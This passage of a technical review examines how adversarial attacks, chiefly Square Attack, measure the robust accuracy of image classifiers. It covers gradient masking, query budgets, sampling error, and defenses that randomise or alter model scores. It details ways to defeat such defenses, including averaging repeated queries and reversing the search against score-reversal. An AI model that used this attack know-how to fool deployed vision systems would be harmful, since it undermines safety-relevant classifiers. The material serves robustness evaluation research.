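| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a bound of 2.5, the network's measured robust accuracy is 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts. A single run of Square Attack shows that the true figure is at most 2.4%. The PGD results alone suggest that 36.0% is too high, since measured accuracy keeps falling steeply with every tenfold increase in restarts.

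The other black-box attacks show that an attack can avoid using the network's gradients and still fail. Bandits estimates the gradient, and masking can make those estimates misleading too. SignHunter fails because it changes every pixel by the same amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so to stay within an l2 bound of 2.5, it can change each one by only 2.5/√784, or about 0.09. The network was trained on changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, so it easily withstands these smaller ones.

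An l2 attack can instead use the same perturbation budget on a few pixels, for instance by changing six from black to white. Square Attack's l2 version can concentrate its changes in this way.

An l2 bound alone doesn't make Square Attack stronger than gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically for l2 robustness, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at least ten percentage points higher under Square Attack than under APGD-T wherever they reported both figures.

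### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested two defenses that alter the logits during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two training images, while logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both can make the loss so uneven that most PGD runs end at a poor local maximum. Researchers had broken both defenses in 2018, but only by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times.

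In the table, "many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Square Attack had one run of up to 20,000 queries. The bounds are 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | PGD, 1 restart | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
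| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

PGD with many restarts is slightly stronger than Square Attack on three of the four models, so gradients still help an attacker who can run enough restarts. On MNIST, Square Attack gets similar results with a small fraction of the computation, since PGD with 10,000 restarts runs at least 10,000 gradient searches per image. A single PGD run would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 55 percentage points on both MNIST models.

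SignHunter does almost as badly as a single PGD run on MNIST, even though it relies on comparing scores, like Square Attack. Square Attack may get past the obstacles because it can return to any part of the image with a new random square.

### A differentiable network with masked gradients

The defenses so far date from 2020 or earlier, but gradient masking still occurs in newer work. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced an extreme case with a network that has no suspicious components. They placed a denoising network in front of an ordinary, non-robust classifier and froze the classifier. They adversarially trained only the denoising network, for at most one epoch (a single pass through the training images) and with a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens of epochs.

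With a ResNet-18 as the classifier on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 88% under PGD, 75% under APGD and FAB-T together, and 1% under Square Attack. For about three quarters of the test images, Square Attack found adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

Every operation in the combined network is differentiable. The front part also has a skip connection, which carries the image past the intermediate layers and normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues checked whether numerical errors could explain the result and found no evidence that they did. The same recipe worked every time on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several types of classifier.

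A plausible explanation is that adversarial training rewards anything that makes PGD fail. With a frozen classifier and very small updates, disrupting PGD's search may be much easier than removing the adversarial examples. Nothing in the code suggests masking, so Square Attack is useful here even though the evaluator has the weights. It is not a complete safeguard, because Boytsov and colleagues also made Square Attack less effective by choosing at random among several such networks.

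### What Square Attack adds on current models

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Square Attack contributed little to AutoAttack's 2020 results. It can't have lowered the measured robust accuracy by more than the gap between AutoAttack's result and that of the best gradient attack. This gap is at most 0.07 points, or seven images out of 10,000, for 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks with useful gradients, and at most 0.3 points for the other four. On the five CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness, AutoAttack's result equals APGD-T's exactly, so Square Attack added nothing.

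The results are similar for a newer network, RaWideResNet-70-16, which was fourth on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026 with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. The table breaks down the network's standard AutoAttack run on all 10,000 test images.

| Attack | Images received | Images broken | Robust accuracy afterwards | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | 9,327 | 1,937 | 73.90% | 0.5 hours |
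| APGD-T | 7,390 | 282 | 71.08% | 3.5 hours |
| FAB-T | 7,108 | 1 | 71.07% | 6.3 hours |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 71.07% | 13.2 hours |

Square Attack made about 35.5 million queries and found no new adversarial examples. It took more than half of the 23.5-hour evaluation because it uses the full query budget on almost every image that reaches it. The two APGD attacks alone would have given a robust accuracy of 71.08% after four hours.

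This breakdown covers only one network, and a complete count would need the same breakdown for every model on the leaderboard. Still, it fits the 2020 results, and gradient attacks usually work on the models that RobustBench's entry rules allow.

Adding more gradient attacks may not help much. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested an ImageNet network trained to have small gradients, which might well suggest gradient masking. The plus version of AutoAttack increased attack success by only 0.08% over the standard version and took more than five times as much computation.

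As the MeanSparse models showed, however, an attack adapted to the defense can still find adversarial examples that all four of AutoAttack's components miss.

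## How query budget, perturbation size and sample size move the figure

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same network and publish different robust accuracies because they allowed different numbers of queries, set different perturbation bounds or tested different images. Some of these choices hardly affect the result, while others change it by more than ten percentage points.

### Query budget

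An evaluator can use extra queries for longer runs or for restarts. Each restart of Square Attack begins from new random stripes, and an image counts as broken if any run breaks it. The table compares AutoAttack's setting for Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries, with much larger budgets. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | One run of 5,000 queries | Larger budget | Robust accuracy with the larger budget |
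| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 20.44% | 10 runs of 10,000 queries | 8.0% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 88.56% | 50 runs of 20,000 queries | 88.25% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 92.97% | 50 runs of 20,000 queries | 92.58% |

On the k-winners-take-all network, Croce and Hein allowed up to 20 times as many queries, and robust accuracy fell by more than 12 points. They used 500 images for the test with more queries, but the sampling error at a robust accuracy of 8% is about 2.4 points, far less than the drop. On Mądry's MNIST network, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 200 times as many queries, and robust accuracy fell by 0.31 points, or 31 images out of 10,000.

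Restarts help most on images that a single run breaks only some of the time. If a single run has a 10% chance of breaking an image, ten independent runs all fail 35% of the time, and fifty all fail about 0.5% of the time. If an image has no adversarial examples, every run fails. Many images are probably of the kind that restarts help with for the k-winners-take-all network, because its scores jump whenever the set of winning units changes, and an attack that gets stuck from one starting point may succeed from another. The longer runs also reach smaller squares than AutoAttack's. The experiment changed both the length and the number of runs, so it can't show which mattered more.

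The best white-box result on Mądry's MNIST network at the time was 88.13% robust accuracy, 12 images below Square Attack's 88.25%. Two very different kinds of search, both with large budgets, gave almost the same figure, so it's likely, though not proven, that few of the remaining images have adversarial examples.

### What a curve of robust accuracy against queries shows

Measured robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as the attack makes more queries. A published figure is the accuracy at the last query. If accuracy is still falling steeply at that point, the figure depends heavily on the query budget. If it has been flat for thousands of queries, running the same attack longer will probably change the figure little.

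A flat curve can also mean that the attack can't improve its perturbation any further. SimBA, an older score-based attack, adds a series of small changes, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, so it can't undo a bad choice. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, its success rate stopped rising once the perturbation had reached the l2 bound, while Square Attack and Bandits kept finding adversarial examples on the same networks.

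The ranking of attacks can also change with the query budget. On the robust ResNet-50 that Oe and colleagues attacked, SignHunter was ahead of Square Attack after 100 queries but behind after 1,000. On an undefended Inception v3, Square Attack led every competitor by more than ten points at some budget between 100 and 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, its failure rate was 0.3% and SignHunter's was 1.0%, so comparing them only at the full budget would have hidden most of the difference.

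Plotting robust accuracy against query budget requires no extra queries. The evaluator records the query at which the attack succeeded on each image and can then calculate robust accuracy for every smaller budget. These figures may differ from those of a run planned for the smaller budget, however, because the original Square Attack adjusts its schedule of square sizes to the total number of queries.

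### Perturbation size

Most papers that compare black-box attacks on undefended ImageNet networks use a perturbation bound of 0.05 (12.75/255). Evaluations of robust ImageNet models use 4/255, less than a third of that. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack at both bounds on three undefended networks, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Network | Failure rate, 0.05 | Failure rate, 4/255 | Average queries, 0.05 | Average queries, 4/255 | Median, 0.05 | Median, 4/255 |
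| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 0.0% | 0.5% | 31 | 424 | 1 | 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 73 | 652 | 11 | 213 |
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 5.4% | 197 | 1,013 | 24 | 391 |

At 4/255, the attack needs 5 to 14 times as many queries on average as at 0.05. The stripes alone fooled VGG on most images at 0.05, but they no longer do at the smaller bound. Even so, Square Attack still fools two of the three networks on nearly every image.

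Adversarial training makes a much larger difference at the same bound. Djilani and colleagues measured a success rate of 16.05% at 4/255 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A black-box attack that succeeds on 99% of images at 0.05 on an undefended network may therefore fail on most images in RobustBench's setting.

The bound can also change which attack looks stronger. In the l2 tests on Mądry's MNIST network, PGD with 100 restarts was stronger than Bandits at a bound of 2.0 but weaker at 2.5.

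Robust accuracy measured at 4/255 is also a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255, though probably a loose one, because any adversarial example within 4/255 of the original image is also within 8/255. A figure measured at 8/255 gives no upper bound at 4/255 unless someone checks the size of each successful perturbation.

### Targeted attacks and the starting size of the squares

Robust accuracy measures resistance to untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks are much harder. On Inception v3 at a bound of 0.05, Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries to produce any wrong class and 2,859 to produce a randomly chosen one. Andriushchenko and colleagues raised the limit to 100,000 queries for the targeted test, and the attack succeeded on every image. Under l2, the targeted attack failed on 33.5% of images even with 60,000 queries, while the untargeted attack failed on 7.1% with 10,000.

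A failure rate for a single random target would therefore overstate robust accuracy. AutoAttack avoids this problem by aiming at nine classes in turn.

The starting size of the squares varies widely between experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 5% of the image for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 1% for targeted ones, while AutoAttack starts at 80%. On a 224×224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide at 5% and 200 pixels wide at 80%.

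On undefended networks, such settings mostly affect how many queries the attack needs. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, changed how many squares the attack adds per query. Adding 16 squares instead of one raised the average number of queries on Inception v3 from 218 to 431, but the failure rate rose only from 0.4% to 0.9%. Changing when the squares shrink had even less effect. These networks are so easy to fool that the failure rate has little room to change. But on the robust CIFAR-10 model that Yatsura and colleagues tested, two schedules gave robust accuracies 2.8 percentage points apart.

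### Image resolution

Square Attack's disadvantage on larger images also appears in results from Alter and colleagues, who attacked networks that had not been adversarially trained, using a subset of ImageNet and a perturbation size of 8/255. They used smaller images for larger networks to save memory. KANs are networks built from learned curves instead of ordinary weights.

| Image width | Network | Clean accuracy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
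| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 224 pixels | small, ordinary | 79.8% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| 224 pixels | small, KAN | 76.2% | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| 160 pixels | medium, ordinary | 77.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| 160 pixels | medium, KAN | 78.2% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| 112 pixels | large, ordinary | 73.4% | 34.8% | 0.6% |
| 112 pixels | large, KAN | 72.8% | 22.2% | 0.8% |

Square Attack does better as the images get smaller, but the networks also get larger, so the table can't separate the two effects. Results from the same study on 32×32 images suggest that resolution matters more. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under Square Attack never exceeded 1.48% for any network, and the large networks were no easier to attack than the small ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the large networks were harder to attack.

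Resolution can't be the whole explanation, though. On an undefended ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues broke 99.7% of ImageNet images at half the bound, with a median of 213 queries. Alter and colleagues allowed fewer queries, but their maximum of 3,000 is still far above this median. Their networks or their attack settings must account for much of the gap. Their networks use 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, and don't shrink the image until after the last convolutional layer. Such networks may react differently to large flat patches, but nobody has tested this.

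### Architecture

The argument for square perturbations depends on small filters that slide across neighbouring pixels, so the attack might work less well on networks that process images differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area with the same number of weights. Square Attack fooled these networks on every image at a perturbation bound of 0.05, averaging 48 to 86 queries, about the same as on VGG and ResNet-50.

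Vision transformers differ more, because they cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and combine information across patches through a mechanism called attention. A square that covers parts of several patches changes each only partly, and vertical stripes may not have the effect they have on sliding filters. But the numbers for each patch are also weighted sums of its pixel values, so changing many neighbouring values at once could still work well.

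The closest evidence comes from Djilani and colleagues, who attacked two sizes of Swin, a transformer, and two of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, all with the same kind of defense. The table lists attack success rates on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 4/255, with standard deviations for Square Attack.

| Network | Type | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 28.01% | 8.90% ± 0.10 |
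| Swin-B | transformer | 27.14% | 8.71% ± 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 25.95% | 8.56% ± 0.04 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 25.98% | 8.65% ± 0.11 |

Square Attack does about equally well on both types. However, Swin limits attention to small neighbourhoods of patches, which makes it more like a convolutional network than a plain vision transformer. The study's other transformer, a ViT-S, begins with convolutional layers and has a different defense. It is therefore still unclear whether stripes and squares work less well on plain vision transformers.

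Model size made a clearer difference among older convolutional networks with ordinary adversarial training. Square Attack's success rate was 20.58% against a ResNet-18 and 15.09% against a much larger WideResNet-50-2, while AutoAttack's fell from 50.53% to 42.87%.

### Random seeds

Square Attack chooses its stripes, positions and colours at random, so two runs can succeed on different images. The effect on robust accuracy is usually small. Djilani and colleagues give standard deviations for seven networks, the largest of which is 0.21 points. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack with ten seeds on 1,000 images against Mądry's MNIST network and found a robust accuracy of 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or one image.

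The seed matters more when the attack's success depends on chance. On the same network under an l2 bound of 2.0, the standard deviation was 1.4 points. In the l-infinity test, robust accuracy barely changed across seeds, but the average number of queries was 299 with a standard deviation of 47. A 10% difference in average queries between two attacks on this network could easily be due to the seed.

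### Sampling error

Many evaluations use only part of a test set because attacks are slow. If an attack leaves a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly classified, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 50%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

| Images | Margin at 50% | Margin at 10% or 90% |
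| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 images survives the attack, it gives a margin of error of zero, although a model with a true robust accuracy of 3% would still produce this result about one time in twenty.

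The margin indicates how far accuracy on the sample is likely to be from accuracy on a larger set of images. If the evaluator attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, there is no sampling error for that test set, and the margin of ±1.0 point applies only to predictions of accuracy on new images of the same kind. If the evaluator attacks a random 1,000 of the test images, the margin for the full test set is ±2.9 points, slightly smaller than the ±3.1 in the table.

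A weak attack can only make robust accuracy look too high, but sampling error can shift the figure in either direction, so a figure from a sample is not a guaranteed upper bound for the full test set. On MNIST, one run per image gave 87.0% on 1,000 images, while 50 runs per image gave 88.25% on all 10,000. The weaker attack produced the lower figure, most likely because its 1,000 images happened to be slightly easier to break. The difference of 1.25 points is well within the sampling error of about 2 points, but it is more than twelve times the standard deviation across seeds. A small standard deviation between runs on the same images therefore does not measure how representative those images are.

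### Comparing attacks image by image

When two attacks run on the same images, both face the same mix of easy and hard ones, so much of the sampling error in the difference between them cancels out. Suppose attack A leaves 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified and attack B leaves 485. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 1.5 points with a margin of error of 4.4 points, which is inconclusive. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

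| | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images only A breaks | 5 | 200 |
| Images only B breaks | 20 | 215 |
| Images that survive both | 480 | 285 |
| Difference between A and B | 1.5 ± 1.0 points | 1.5 ± 4.0 points |
| Robust accuracy, worst case over both | 48.0% | 28.5% |

Only the images on which the attacks disagree help show which is stronger. In the first case there are 25 of them, and B alone succeeds on 20. If the attacks were equally strong, McNemar's test gives a split at least this uneven about once in 250 comparisons. In the second case, the split is 215 to 200, which could easily be chance. But running both attacks is far more useful there, because together they lower robust accuracy to 28.5%.

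Average query counts can mislead when they cover only successful attacks. Under l2 on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries per successful attack and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average includes many harder images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack had all broken, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

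### Settings to report

Even careful papers can leave their settings unclear. For the 50-run test on MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues give the starting square size as 0.8 in the main text and 0.3 in the supplement. Djilani and colleagues report a 79% success rate for Square Attack at 16/255 with twice the usual queries. Elsewhere they report 79.04% on the undefended network, which adversarial training lowers to 16.06%. It is unclear whether the 79% and 79.04% figures are two similar results or the same result described in two ways.

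The version of an attack's code also affects its measured failure rate. With the same bound, query limit and types of network, Wang measured a failure rate of 8.4% for Bandits on Inception v3, while Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 3.4% after fixing the bug in its code. For Square Attack, the two papers report similar failure rates of 0.5% and 0.3%.

For another researcher to reproduce and compare a result, a report should state:

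- the exact network, including how it rescales its input, and its clean accuracy on the attacked images
- the norm and the bound, with the scale of the pixel values
- how many images the evaluator attacked, which ones, and whether the count includes those that the network misclassified before the attack
- whether the attack was targeted, how the evaluator chose the targets, and which loss the attack used
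- the queries per run, the number of restarts, and whether an image counted as broken after any successful run
- the starting size of the squares, the schedule, and whether the schedule was adjusted to the query budget
- the code version and the random seeds, with the spread across repeated runs
- the sampling error, if the evaluator used only part of the test set
- for each image, whether the attack succeeded and after how many queries, so that others can draw the curve and compare attacks on the same images

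## Defenses that randomise, purify or alter the model's output

Square Attack reads the model's scores once to decide whether to keep each square, which works only if the scores reflect the image's true margin. A defense can make the scores unreliable by adding randomness to the model or by changing the scores before the attacker sees them. Either method can raise accuracy under Square Attack by tens of percentage points, even if every adversarial example still exists.

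### How noise misleads the search

Suppose the true margin of an image is 0.70, and randomness in the model adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.10 to every reading. A square with no real effect may give a reading of 0.45. The attack keeps that square and records 0.45 as the best margin so far. If the next square lowers the true margin to 0.60, the attack keeps it only if the reading falls below 0.45, which happens about 7% of the time. The record also gets harder to beat as the run goes on, because the lowest of 1,000 readings of an unchanged margin is typically about 0.32 below the true value.

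The attacker can avoid an outdated record by reading the current image again before each comparison, but both readings still contain noise. Expectation over transformation, the averaging technique in AutoAttack's rand version, reduces that noise by running the model M times on each image and comparing the averages. This shrinks the typical error by a factor of √M. The table gives the chance that the attacker rejects a square that really lowers the margin, with the same noise as above.

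| Real drop in the margin | One reading of each image | Average of 20 readings of each image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 24% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 42% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 38% |

Averaging almost eliminates mistakes about large improvements but helps much less with small ones. It also takes more queries. With 20 readings per image, 5,000 queries are enough for at most 250 squares.

A gradient attack can average too, and each run gives it far more information than the single margin that Square Attack receives.

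### Randomised models in the 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein attacked several randomised CIFAR-10 classifiers. En5RN is an ensemble of five residual networks with noise added inside them. JEM is a classifier that also learns what typical images look like. JEM-10 uses what it learned to adjust each image in ten partly random steps before classifying it, while JEM-0 skips these steps. The last column gives the robust accuracy that each defense's own paper reported.

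| Model | Bound | Clean | Square Attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| En5RN | 8/255 | 82.39% | 78.61% | 48.81% | 45.56% | 51.48% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82% | 73.12% | 7.19% | 6.36% | 19.8% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 90.99% | 79.32% | 11.69% | 9.92% | 47.6% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82% | 89.52% | 42.98% | 42.55% | 50.8% |

On En5RN, Croce and Hein used their modified Square Attack, which tested up to 1,000 squares per image, a fifth of the usual number, and ran the model 20 times on each. The total of up to 20,000 runs per image was four times the usual number. The attack lowered accuracy by less than four points, while APGD-CE lowered it by almost 34. Under Square Attack alone, En5RN would look about 25 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' deterministic network, although the two models' accuracies under AutoAttack differ by less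 than two points. The noise and the shorter search probably both contribute to this gap, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Noise explains much less of the result on JEM-0. Croce and Hein found that randomness had little influence on this model, so they attacked it with five restarts and no averaging. Its accuracy was still 66 points higher under Square Attack than under APGD-CE. JEM-0 therefore resembles Chan's deterministic network, on which gradient attacks worked and Square Attack mostly failed.

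The attack on JEM-10 reused the adversarial examples built on JEM-0. The ten random steps restored the correct label on only a few of them, raising accuracy under APGD-CE from 7.19% to 11.69%. In the original evaluation, the same steps had raised measured accuracy by almost 28 percentage points.

APGD-CE was the strongest single attack in all nine tests of randomised models, and AutoAttack always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. Croce and Hein tested a third defense on 1,000 images but did not report a Square Attack figure for it. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%, or from 52.8% to 26.3% when the defense was combined with adversarial training.

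### Small noise on every query

Some defenses add noise specifically to stop query-based attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the network classifies it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5/255. The network needs no retraining, but it can tolerate more noise if it is first fine-tuned on noisy images.

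The table gives the share of images on which Square Attack failed at a bound of 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries. For each defense, Qin and colleagues chose the attack settings that worked best, including the number of runs to average.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack failed | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.60% | 2% | 74.90% | 0% |
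| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60% | 11.6% | 73.00% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.40% | 37.8% | 71.15% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% | 61.60% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.40% | 73.0% | 58.15% | 38.6% |

Noise alone protects only about one image in ten from this attack. It helps an adversarially trained network more, raising the attack's failure rate by about 23 percentage points on both datasets.

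Qin and colleagues' results show that averaging substantially helps Square Attack get around the noise, although they conclude that it does little to help an attacker. In a separate test with the total fixed at 10,000 queries, the attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 was 30.1% without averaging, 16.2% with five runs per image and 12.1% with ten. On ImageNet, averaging reduced it from 35.3% to 17.1%. Averaging over ten runs more than halved the failure rate, even though the attack could test only a tenth as many squares. But NES, a query attack that estimates the gradient from small random changes, did slightly worse on ImageNet with averaging because it could take fewer steps.

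An attacker can also make larger changes, whose effects stand out more clearly from the noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested a very similar defense against eight attacks and reported that it stopped most of them with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind overestimated the protection from small noise because it overlooked the attacker's choice of step size. With noise of 0.01, NES almost never failed once its own random changes were as large as the noise. Larger squares can help Square Attack in the same way, but only up to a point. Raising the starting value for square size from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

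Qin and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If a square would really change the margin by h, they prove that

probability that noise reverses the decision ≤ 2 · L · ν · √d / |h|,

where ν is the size of the noise, d is the number of pixel values and L is the most that the margin can change per unit of l2 distance. The formula matches the intuition that large noise and small improvements favour the defender. But it limits how often noise can mislead the attacker, whereas a guarantee for the defender would have to show that noise misleads the attacker at least a certain share of the time. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, raise this objection.

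The limit is also too loose to be informative in typical cases. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.02, the numerator is about 2.2 · L. At a bound of 0.05, a 10×10 square that flips all 300 values it covers moves the image by 0.1 × √300, or 1.73, so h is at most 1.73 · L. The limit is therefore at least 1.28, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

The noise does not stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can average the gradient over many runs, or remove the noise and attack the network underneath. Averaging helped Zhang and colleagues break a more complicated noisy defense. A network protected only by a little input noise would probably be even easier to break, since gradient attacks fool undefended networks on nearly every image.

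### Scores that lead the search the wrong way

Another approach leaves the image and the network alone and changes only the scores. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) make the margin appear to grow when it is really shrinking. They divide the possible margins into intervals 6 units wide and reverse the direction within each one. If m is the true margin and c is the midpoint of its interval, the model adjusts its logits so that the attacker sees

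displayed margin = c − (m − c).

| True margin | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed margin | 11.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

Suppose Square Attack starts at a true margin of 6.5. A square that lowers the true margin to 5.9 appears to lower it from 11.5 to 0.1, so the attack keeps it. A square that then lowers the true margin to 4 appears to raise it, so the attack discards it. The search is now stuck unless a single square takes the true margin from 5.9 to below zero.

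The adjustment leaves the predicted labels almost unchanged, so ordinary users notice little difference. It also makes the model's stated confidence slightly more accurate. The table gives robust accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.09% | 9.25% |
| Input noise | 49.15% | 50.54% |
| Adversarial training | 67.44% | 51.11% |
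| AAA | 80.59% | 62.51% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy with AAA was 81.36% after 100 queries, and the next 2,400 queries lowered it by less than one percentage point because the search had stalled.

The first row of the table shows that AAA barely changes the actual robust accuracy. AAA preserves the network's labels, so an adversarial example that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. Square Attack fools the undefended CIFAR-10 network on all but 0.09% of images, so the defended network's robust accuracy can't be meaningfully higher than that. An attacker with the weights can skip AAA's adjustment and compute gradients from the original logits.

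Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not improve robustness against white-box attacks and would misleadingly raise the robust accuracy that AutoAttack reports. AutoAttack uses the logits it receives, so if an evaluator includes AAA's adjustment in the model, the gradient attacks receive misleading logits, as Square Attack does. If all four attacks fail for this reason, AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack won't appear.

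AAA also leaves a model vulnerable to other black-box attacks, such as decision-based and transfer attacks, which don't need the model's scores. Chen and colleagues consider both less practical, because decision-based attacks usually take thousands of queries and transfer attacks need suitable training data. But when they tested QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the target's outputs, accuracy with AAA fell to 49.63%.

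### Attacks that adapt to altered scores

An attacker who suspects that the scores are reversed can keep the squares that seem to make the attack less successful. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 queries, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. So they designed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the displayed margin rises and falls along a smooth wave. With AAA-sine, accuracy stayed above 76% whether the attacker searched in the usual direction, the opposite one or both.

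Fu and colleagues found that this second version also fails against a simple change to the attack when the attacker has more queries. Their attack searches normally until it has made no progress for a set number of steps, then reverses direction until it stalls again, and keeps alternating. It does not need to know the formula behind the scores. This result weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that attackers would need many queries and much effort to work out the defense.

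Fu and colleagues also propose a replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD). It cuts each interval into many narrow strips that alternate between showing the true direction and the reversed one. An attacker can't tell which kind of strip the current image is in, so it can't rely on either direction for long.

They tested four tactics on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly, with a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Two of the tactics sometimes accept an apparently worse square to escape a dead end, with a probability that is either fixed or declines over time. The table shows accuracy on a RegNet-Y, a convolutional network.

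| Tactic | No defense | Noise of 0.02 | AAA-linear (first version) | AAA-sine | DLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Square Attack | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reversing when stuck | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepting worse squares, fixed probability | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accepting worse squares, declining probability | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

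Reversing the search breaks the first version of AAA on most images and lowers the second version's accuracy by about 20 points. DLD keeps at least 66.3% accuracy under all four tactics, the highest worst-case accuracy in the table. But the tactic that produced this minimum is a poor attack in general. It leaves an undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% for the standard attack, so DLD adds less than five points against it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DLD would fare against an adaptive attack that also works well on undefended networks.

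The figures for noise are probably too favourable as well, since none of the four tactics averages over repeated queries. Qin and colleagues' best attack failed on only 10.1% of images with the same noise and bound. They used a different network, a ResNet-50, and allowed four times as many queries, but their other tests suggest that averaging accounts for a good part of the difference.

Fu and colleagues prove that if no single update can change the margin by more than 0.5, a greedy search gets through a 6-unit interval of a randomised DLD at most 0.05% of the time, however many queries it makes. The proof doesn't cover attackers who use other search rules. Like AAA, DLD never changes a label, so it doesn't affect decision-based attacks or white-box attacks on the underlying network.

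### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the incoming image to mask the perturbation, then runs the generator to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If it adds too little noise, the perturbation survives, but too much noise also destroys the content that determines the label.

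On CIFAR-10, the denoising takes 100 steps, each of which runs a large network. This makes gradient attacks difficult, because the memory normally needed to compute the gradient grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every intermediate result. They averaged gradients over 20 runs to handle the randomness. They ran both the standard and rand versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower robust accuracy, since the standard version was stronger in a few cases.

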